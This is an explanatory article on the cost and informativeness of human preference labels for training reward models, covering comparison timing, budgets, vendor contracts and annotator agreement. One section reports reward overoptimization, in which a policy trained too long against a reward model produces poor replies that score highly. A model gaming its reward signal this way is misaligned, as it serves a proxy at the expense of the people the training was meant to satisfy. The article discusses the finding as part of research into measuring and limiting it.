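# The cost of human preference labels for training language models: how many comparisons reward models need and why long conversations are harder to label

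## How human comparisons train a language model

A large language model gets most of its abilities from a first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. After this stage, it can continue almost any passage, but next-token prediction does little to separate helpful answers from evasive or invented ones, so developers train the model further. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and developers can use the result as a training signal, but nobody can write such a check for the tone of a condolence letter. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes human preferences as the fallback for such tasks, where no answer is simply correct.

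Developers usually collect human preferences as comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each judgement is called a label, and the person who makes it, paid or volunteer, is called an annotator. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score that predicts human preference. The developer then trains the language model on those scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now use labels from AI models alongside human labels, but the proportions remain unknown for the latest systems, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*.

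### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model has usually already been trained on example answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It picks each token partly at random, so the developer can run it twice and get two different replies. Reply A describes sunlight bouncing off the air. Reply B is accurate but relies on the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. The annotator reads the prompt and both replies and chooses A. The resulting record contains the prompt, both replies and the choice, but in most systems not the annotator's reasons.

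Developers next use the record to train the reward model, which is a language model with a different final layer. In place of the layer that gives a probability for every possible next token, they attach a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reward models of 6 billion parameters for language models of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. The reward model scores A and B separately, and a training step adjusts its parameters so that A's score rises relative to B's. Each record changes the scores very little, but after training on thousands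 of them, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

The last stage trains the language model, which is called the policy. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in the early systems, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. This stage uses prompts and computing time but no new human labels, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a very large number of training steps.

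Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the same comparisons, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains. Meta used both a reward model and DPO for the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, its engineers trained the reward model on all the comparisons they had and used only the latest batches for DPO.

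### From choices to scores

The link between a choice and a score comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows the step from there to the form that reward models use. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the formula becomes

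P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts about a 69% chance that an annotator will prefer A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player will beat the other.

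Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developer computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the parameters to reduce it. In the example, if the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picks B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. The push on the scores differs as well. Its strength equals one minus the probability that the reward model had given to the actual choice, so the surprising choice of B pushes with a force of 0.69 and the expected choice of A with only 0.31. A choice that the reward model already predicted with near certainty teaches it almost nothing.

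The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale and that mistakes become rare as the gap between two replies widens. Neither assumption holds exactly. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer. Lambert objects more broadly that preferences drift, depend on framing and mix many qualities (honesty, tone, length) that one number cannot separate. The fit can still be good in practice. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted probabilities with people's choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found a close match for a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and slight underconfidence when they mixed in comparisons about harm. Both checks used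 replies like those in the training data. When Bai and colleagues trained policies towards much higher scores, the predictions became less reliable.

Reward model accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model scores the human-preferred reply higher. Guessing would give 50%. Annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators, or one annotator on two occasions, choose the same reply. In the InstructGPT work, annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate on annotators whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% accurate on new annotators. Because people disagree about the same pairs, a reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy, and a figure in the low seventies is better than it looks. Accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", also measures the developer's aim, a better policy, only indirectly.

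### Why comparisons and not marks or model answers

An annotator could instead give each reply a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both methods with an artificial judge that knew the true score. Learning from comparisons worked much better on simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely from task to task. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people rating text also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores in artificial tests. So although a comparison in principle carries less information than a score,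 it loses little of what people can reliably provide.

The other alternative is to have people write good answers for the model to imitate. Judging is easier than writing, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not produce themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, describes a further weakness of imitation. A model trained to reproduce human text gets no signal that an invented fact is worse than an odd choice of synonym, and it learns from careless examples as well as good ones. The paper's models, trained on comparisons, wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset. This result does not show which method gives more for the same money, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written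 summaries for comparison. Most developers use both methods, starting with written examples and then adding comparisons.

The reply chosen in a comparison is only better than the other one, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong.

### Rankings and the pairs inside them

Annotators spend much of their effort understanding the prompt, so it is more efficient to show them more than two replies per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four replies. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

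Those 36 pairs provide less information than 36 separate judgements would. They share one prompt, one annotator and nine replies, and the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, each reply appeared in as many as eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, memorising its examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. Each prompt then counted once, and the reward model had to process each reply only once. Comparing the sizes of two datasets therefore requires knowing whether "comparisons" means human judgements or pairs extracted from rankings.

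### How far a policy can follow the scores

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. A policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce poor replies that score highly. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to show that light training against a reward model improved summaries, but further training made them worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

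Developers therefore keep track of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained policy and the original model give every reply the same probability and grows as they part. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward,

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. A divergence budget states the same idea as a fixed limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as a cap K on the average KL divergence, within which the policy seeks the highest score it can get. (This K has nothing to do with the number of replies in a ranking.)

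Best-of-n sampling illustrates the scale of these units. The developer leaves the policy unchanged, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Picking the best of 16 uses about 1.8 units, and picking the best of 1,000 about 5.9. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true quality of replies changes as divergence grows. To avoid the expense of human labels, the study used a large reward model as a simulated annotator, which supplied both the comparisons and the true quality of each reply. For best-of-n, true quality followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty above). The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. More comparisons raised the true scores and reduced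 the decline. Although the penalty is widely used, in the study's reinforcement learning runs it acted like stopping early and gave no measurable gain in true quality at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

The other remedy is to collect on-policy data, which are comparisons between replies written by the current version of the model being trained (the policy). In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers reported that reward model accuracy can degrade quickly as the policy changes, and they gathered new comparisons from the latest version before each round of tuning. How much this helps depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during training on Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels of the original model's output. On simpler tasks of writing in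 a given style, they saw no real difference. Where the effect is strong, old labels go out of date and the developer has to keep buying new ones.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. They had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. It learned to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style but was less successful at summarising, where it mostly copied whole sentences. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries with larger models and closer supervision of their annotators.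 By 2022 the method was being used to train general assistants. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size, and at Anthropic Bai and colleagues applied the method to open-ended conversation.

A conversation is a series of turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. Bai and colleagues had annotators chat with the model, choose between two candidate replies at every turn and continue from the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and each choice after the first depended on everything said before it. The 2017 experiments with clips had already shown a similar trade-off. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, and beyond a certain length the time an annotator needed grew roughly in proportion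 to the clip's length.

Anyone paying for these labels needs to know how many comparisons are enough to train a reward model that can safely be used to train a policy, and how the cost changes when labelers judge a conversation instead of a single reply.

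## What a comparison costs in time, money and management

Before anyone can compare two replies, someone has to write a prompt. The annotator then reads the prompt and both replies, checks facts or runs code if the answer depends on them, and decides which is better. A reviewer may then look over some of the labels, and a vendor that supplies the annotators takes a share of the price. Researchers have timed the annotator's work from reading to deciding, but there are far fewer figures for the rest.

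### How long one comparison takes

An annotator needs about a minute to compare two replies in a short conversation. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports times for 32 professional annotators who chose between two replies in assistant dialogues of three to five turns. They took a mean of 57.4 seconds to judge which reply was more helpful and 56.2 seconds to judge which was more harmless. The medians were lower, at 47 and 48 seconds, because a minority of slow cases pulled the mean up. The mean is the better figure for a budget, since the buyer pays for the slow cases too.

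These times leave out every pause longer than 30 seconds, although an employer who pays by the hour pays for those pauses too. The pauses include breaks and perhaps some careful reading by people who were not touching the mouse.

The annotators could also answer that neither reply was better, and did so for 31.1% of the helpfulness pairs and 43.9% of the harmlessness pairs. A neutral answer has no winner, so the standard loss for reward models cannot use it. If only the decided pairs count, each usable comparison took about 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 seconds for harmlessness.

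Asking annotators to explain their choices takes much longer than asking only for the choices. In a second session, the same annotators watched a replay of their own work and explained their thinking aloud. This added 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, bringing the total to between five and a half and six minutes.

Long replies to hard questions take several minutes to compare, even without an explanation. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, for a plain choice between two replies, omitting outliers to reduce the effect of breaks. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised this only to 455 seconds. The researchers had a language model write demanding queries about news articles, research papers, Wikipedia pages and Yelp reviews.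 One query asked for a staff training programme inspired by a review of a quick-service restaurant. Annotators had to think about what a good answer would contain, skim the source document and read both replies closely.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Their project combined human labels with a much larger number from language models. Annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. To save time, the team had models check many of the objective answers in advance, so annotators already had a verdict when they read those replies. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read two replies, so the fastest cases were presumably pairs in which one reply was plainly wrong. The team discarded pairs when annotators could not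 tell which reply was better, so the time spent reading them was wasted.

The three projects differ in how much text people read, how hard the question was, which checks the rules required and what work the recorded times excluded. The amount of text does not fully explain how long a comparison takes. In the dataset that He and colleagues used, the harmlessness dialogues average about 150 tokens and the helpfulness dialogues about 250, yet annotators spent almost the same time on each kind. The study's sample may not match those averages, but deciding whether a reply is harmful seems to take time beyond the reading. A developer who needs a reliable estimate has to run a trial on its own prompts.

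None of these timings includes writing the prompt, because all three projects started from existing or machine-written prompts. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote each prompt before choosing between the replies. The closest available timing comes from *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues at IBM, 2025), in which annotators wrote whole conversations with a chatbot. They estimated that each turn took roughly 7 to 11 minutes. This included finding source passages and correcting the chatbot's answers, so writing a prompt alone should take much less.

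### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons and pays annotators $20 an hour. At 57 seconds each, the work takes about 1,580 hours and costs about $32,000 in wages, or 32 cents per comparison. At 419 seconds each, it takes about 11,600 hours and costs about $233,000, or $2.33 per comparison.

Two common additions raise these figures, the first being extra annotators for each pair. He et al. had three people judge every pair to make the labels more reliable. Doing the same here would triple the wage bill.

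The second is the vendor's share. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* is a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, the buyer pays $1.50 for every dollar of wages. Vendors that specialise in simple comparisons may have different margins, so the last row of the table is only a rough guide.

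| Cost of labelling 100,000 pairs | 57 seconds each | 419 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, one annotator per pair | 1,580 | 11,600 |
| Wages, one annotator per pair | $32,000 | $233,000 |
| Wages, three annotators per pair | $95,000 | $698,000 |
| Price with three annotators and a vendor | $143,000 | $1.05 million |

Wages matter as much as time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise that rate for attorneys. At $400 an hour, a 419-second comparison would cost about $47, and $233,000 would buy about 5,000 comparisons instead of the 100,000 it buys at $20 an hour. Liu and colleagues use a much lower figure of $0.50 per human label in a sample budget, which gives $50,000 for 100,000 pairs. Low wages may partly explain their low prices. If their most expensive pairs also took the longest, $0.70 for five minutes of work comes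 to $8.40 an hour. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs themselves without pay.

Dividing the total hours by the number of annotators does not reliably predict when labelling will finish. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Split among 20 people, 3,000 labels is 150 each, or only 12.5 hours of work a week even at five minutes a label. The annotators either worked part-time or spent only part of their week labelling.

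### Checking the work

The IBM study gives an idea of how much work a buyer may reject. Over about a year, Rosenthal and colleagues gave the same writing task to seven annotators inside the company and 40 at an outside vendor. The researchers could message the in-house group directly and answer questions at once. All contact with the outside group went through a vendor representative, who met the researchers weekly and chose how to pass on their comments.

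The vendor's quality team rejected 309 of the first 800 conversations. IBM's in-house annotators then reviewed a sample of the rest and accepted 69%, so about 42 of every 100 conversations from the outside group would have passed both checks. The reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house group's conversations. Each review took 30 to 45 minutes, as long as the outside annotators typically spent writing a conversation.

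Writing a conversation is much harder than choosing between two replies, so these rejection rates do not apply to comparisons. Reviewing comparisons still costs money, because a reviewer has to read everything the first annotator read to check a label properly. Rechecking a tenth of the labels therefore adds about a tenth to the wage bill.

How a buyer pays annotators also affects who bears the cost of mistakes. IBM paid the in-house group by the hour and the outside group for each accepted conversation, so outside annotators might have to redo rejected work without further pay. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in payment may have affected quality. Their study was not a controlled experiment, and the in-house annotators were also more experienced, so the better results cannot be attributed to closer contact alone.

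### How a contract with a vendor runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. Work begins well before the first delivery, when the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in awkward cases. Annotators for mathematics and programming are in such demand that the buyer has to book them weeks ahead. Vendors tend to favour large or well-known customers, and their standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

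Once collection starts, the vendor delivers a batch of labels every week. The buyer uses the first batches for calibration, checking where annotators have misunderstood the task and having the vendor correct the misunderstandings. Buyers expect to throw away a larger share of these early labels than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, they hope to see the new data improving the model.

To meet that timetable, the buyer needs its training and evaluation systems ready from the start. If training on a batch and measuring the result takes a month, the contract is almost over before the buyer can tell the vendor what to change. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks without a clear improvement and must keep collecting comparisons from models they do not trust. Lambert thinks that even for experienced buyers, millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never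 reaches a final model.

Lambert does not say how many comparisons the $500,000 buys. It would buy about a million if each took 57 seconds, or 143,000 if each took 419 seconds, assuming one annotator per pair, wages of $20 an hour and Mercor's ratio of wages to revenue. Discarding a quarter of the labels raises the price of each remaining label by a third.

### Why labels go out of date

Comparisons also lose value as the policy improves, because a reward model learns from the differences between the replies in its training pairs. Suppose an early policy often ignores a word limit in the prompt. In many pairs, one reply keeps to the limit and the other does not, so the reward model learns to penalise replies that run over. After some training, the policy nearly always keeps to the limit, and its replies differ in subtler ways, such as how well an example fits the question. The old comparisons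 contain little information about those differences, so the developer needs new on-policy data.

Meta therefore collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. At 57 seconds a comparison, the final batch would take about 100 people a 40-hour week. At 419 seconds, it would take more than 700 people. Neither figure includes the time for writing prompts.

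The later comparisons were also harder to make. Between the first batch and the last, the average reply grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and the average example (the conversation with one of the two replies) grew from 547 to 1,008. The average number of turns hardly changed. Meta's annotators found more and more pairs in which the two replies were almost equally good, because the policy had improved.

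Old labels still have some use. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models partly on public datasets, which contain comparisons between texts from other sources, and found no sign that these datasets did harm. Lambert also admits that the need for on-policy data is widely accepted but less well documented. Most of the evidence is that successful projects collected labels in several rounds, and few of them tested what would have happened otherwise.

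If comparisons arrive a few weeks late, they may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Example answers written by people do not go out of date in this way, so a late delivery does less damage.

### What AI companies spend on human data

Press reports give some idea of the sums involved, but most of their figures cover all kinds of human data, not only preference labels. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

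A larger but less well-supported estimate is that each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. It appears in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide on a recruitment company's website, which cites Time magazine. The guide also gives hourly pay ranging from $15 for beginners to more than $500 for some specialists.

None of these totals shows preference comparisons separately. Mercor's revenue includes payments for expert-written tasks and for evaluations of finished models. The Chinese labs' spending includes some reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model can practise a task. The totals are therefore only upper limits on what the companies spend on preferences.

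Much of the newer spending goes on work other than comparisons. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, follows a former journalist who answered an advertisement for writing work paying $45 an hour or more. On a Mercor project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer good. Each task took hours, and none involved choosing between two replies. The project stopped two days after the journalist joined, and a supervisor later announced it was over. The next assignment, rating chatbot conversations against set criteria, was closer to preference labelling. According to the article, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write such criteria.

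Chinese buyers are making the same shift, from simple labels to tasks, environments and programs that check results, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A single record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work about 10,000 yuan. Buyers now also test whether a dataset improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

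Even a slow comparison is cheap at these prices. A lab that has $1 billion a year for human data could spend 1% of it on about 2.9 million comparisons, twice as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. This assumes that each comparison takes 419 seconds and that the lab pays wages of $20 an hour plus a vendor's share. A lab of that size will probably find it harder to recruit suitable annotators and use their labels before the policy changes than to pay for the labels. A small team may be unable to afford even a $500,000 contract, and Lambert reports that many newcomers use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

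## How much one human choice tells the reward model

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives the reward model at most one bit of information. A bit is the information in a reliable yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Human choices carry much less, because annotators often disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Their agreement rates give a rough estimate of how much information a choice carries.

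### From agreement to bits

Suppose that one reply in every pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues compared researchers' choices with those of their annotators on about 320 pairs and found agreement of about 63%. Solving the formula for 0.63 gives p ≈ 0.755, which means that an annotator picks the better reply about three times in four. The information in one such label is

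1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals one bit when p is 1 and zero when p is 0.5. When p is 0.755, it is about 0.2 bits, so one bit takes about five labels, each on a different pair. A quick comparison costs 32 cents in wages, as worked out earlier, so one bit costs about $1.60.

Agreement was higher in OpenAI's projects. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other on 72% of pairs of summaries. On a smaller set, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, as noted earlier, and a second group on that project, hired without a screening test, did so 77.3% of the time.

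| Project | Agreement | Chance one label is right (p) | Bits per label | Chance a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.755 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| InstructGPT, annotators | 72.6% | 0.836 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| OpenAI summaries, researchers and annotators | 77% | 0.867 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Ten extra points of agreement nearly double the information in a label. The two companies managed their annotators differently, which may explain part of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to match the researchers' judgement, tracked each person's agreement and dismissed the weakest performers. Bai and colleagues chose annotators by how well they wrote, did not screen them for agreement and let them decide what "helpful" meant. The tasks also differed, and a short summary of a Reddit post is easier to check than an open-ended chat.

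The figure of 0.2 bits is approximate. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone could shift the agreement rate by about five percentage points either way, which gives a range of 0.12 to 0.28 bits. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The formula also assumes that researchers and annotators are equally good judges. If the researchers had always been right, the annotators would have been right only 63% of the time, and each label would carry 0.05 bits.

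### How ties and filtering change the figures

Agreement also depends on how researchers treat ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair and "no preference" as an option. The two students gave the same answer for 59% of pairs. They picked opposite replies for 19%, so agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as a match with any answer. A fifth of all answers were "no preference". These figures imply that when both students chose a side, they chose the same one about 72% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's figures.

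Other studies show the same effect. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), nearly two-thirds of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that two screened experts gave different answers on 50.1% of items when a tie counted as a separate answer. Much of this disagreement is over whether to call a response "slightly better" or "about the same". Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from studies that count ties.

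Filtering labels after collection can raise agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset, collected up to five ratings of each reply and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining ratings are no longer independent, so the formula above would overstate how much information they give the reward model. A figure as high as the 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured before or after filtering.

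### Whether people repeat their own choices

Differences in taste don't explain all disagreement between annotators, because one annotator can also judge the same pair differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a small test of this. Participants compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one reply drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

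A 68% agreement rate gives p = 0.8 in the agreement formula, so one choice matches a person's settled preference about four times in five and carries 0.28 bits of information about it. These estimates are probably a little low, because anyone who moved to "about the same" was counted as not repeating their choice. The sample is also so small that the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. However, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more data, from HelpSteer3. The researchers held back one annotator's answer and found that, on pairs where the remaining annotators agreed, stronger preferences among them predicted better agreement with the held-back answer.

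Annotators may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose between replies and, four times each, were shown the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 went undetected. Some people justified the swapped reply, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The original choices were therefore not all arbitrary, but a written explanation is weak evidence that an annotator meant the choice.

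### A second label or a new pair

A developer can reduce errors by having three people judge each pair and taking the majority choice. If each person is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.85 when p = 0.755.

Spending the same money on labels for new pairs gives more information than labeling one pair repeatedly. At 63% agreement, the first label on a pair carries 0.20 bits, the second adds 0.15 and the third adds 0.12. Later labels add less because a second annotator who agrees with the first mostly confirms what the developer already believed, and one who disagrees cancels the first label out. Three labels on one pair carry 0.46 bits, or 0.39 if the developer records only the majority choice, compared with 0.59 for one label on each of three pairs.

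In the summary project, annotators agreed with each other and with researchers 72% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the majority vote of three annotators would agree with researchers about 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover as many pairs as possible. For classification, Khetan (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that, with a fixed budget, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly when worker quality exceeds a threshold. Tests on image datasets supported the method but did not involve preferences.

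If annotators have to write the prompts, a second label on an existing pair can be a better use of their time than a new pair, because it takes only judging and no writing. At 63% agreement, the second label gives more information per hour if writing the prompt takes more than about a third as long as comparing the replies. At 72.6% agreement, writing has to take more than about three-quarters as long, because a more reliable first label leaves less for the second to add.

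Even then, this calculation leaves out the benefit of training on new text. The reward model has to score replies to prompts that weren't in its training data, and labeling an old pair again adds no new text. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set. With p = 0.755, a perfect reward model would match only 75.5% of single labels but 85% of majority votes from three labels, which makes it easier to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

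Training can also absorb many random errors, because they pull the scores in both directions and partly cancel. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels in four public datasets. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, although the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. In the weakest case, however, a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its peak accuracy when 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were reversed. A model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

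Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving out the low-confidence labels made the model worse. Removing annotators with poor agreement did not help either. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, dropped every comparison in which the annotator had chosen the weakest preference rating available.

### Carelessness and taste

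All of these calculations assume that every pair has a correct answer, but for many pairs, reasonable people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators preferred different replies, and at least one saw more than a slight difference, on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

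The researchers then read samples of these divided pairs to work out the likely causes, often assigning more than one to a pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other was 53. An annotator could prefer either reply without making a mistake.

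A majority vote reduces recorded disagreement whether it comes from carelessness or from real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short reply. If the developer collects single labels from many people, about 60% of the labels will favour it, and the reward model can learn that proportion. If each label is instead the majority vote of three people, about 65% of the labels will favour the short reply, and with 101 people per vote, about 98% will. This is an improvement if the other 40% were careless, because the vote removes their errors. But if they wanted more detail, the labels overstate how widely people prefer the short reply.

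Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes favoured one reply about as firmly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label lowered the models' confidence on both kinds of pair (from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs in MultiPref) but still did not clearly separate them. The researchers got better results from a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, with a wide range indicating likely disagreement. Even a correct estimate that 60% of people prefer the short reply has limited use if the policy is trained only to maximise the score, since it will then write the short reply for everyone.

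It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the replies, and did not check whether the same annotators would have repeated their choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study allows a rough comparison, because their students also rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. Two students picked opposite replies in 19% of direct comparisons, and their ratings put the replies in opposite order in 14% of cases. A student's direct choice contradicted that student's own ratings 12% of the time. Most of the contradictions between students could therefore have arisen even if they all shared one taste. But changing the question may have changed some answers, so the 12% probably overstates how inconsistent the students were.

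Differences between groups need the same caution. Jha compared ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, using only items where both people in each group gave the same answer. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Chance could produce this rate without any real difference in judgement between the groups. If any two annotators agreed 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the two groups would contradict each other on about 9% of such items (ignoring ties).

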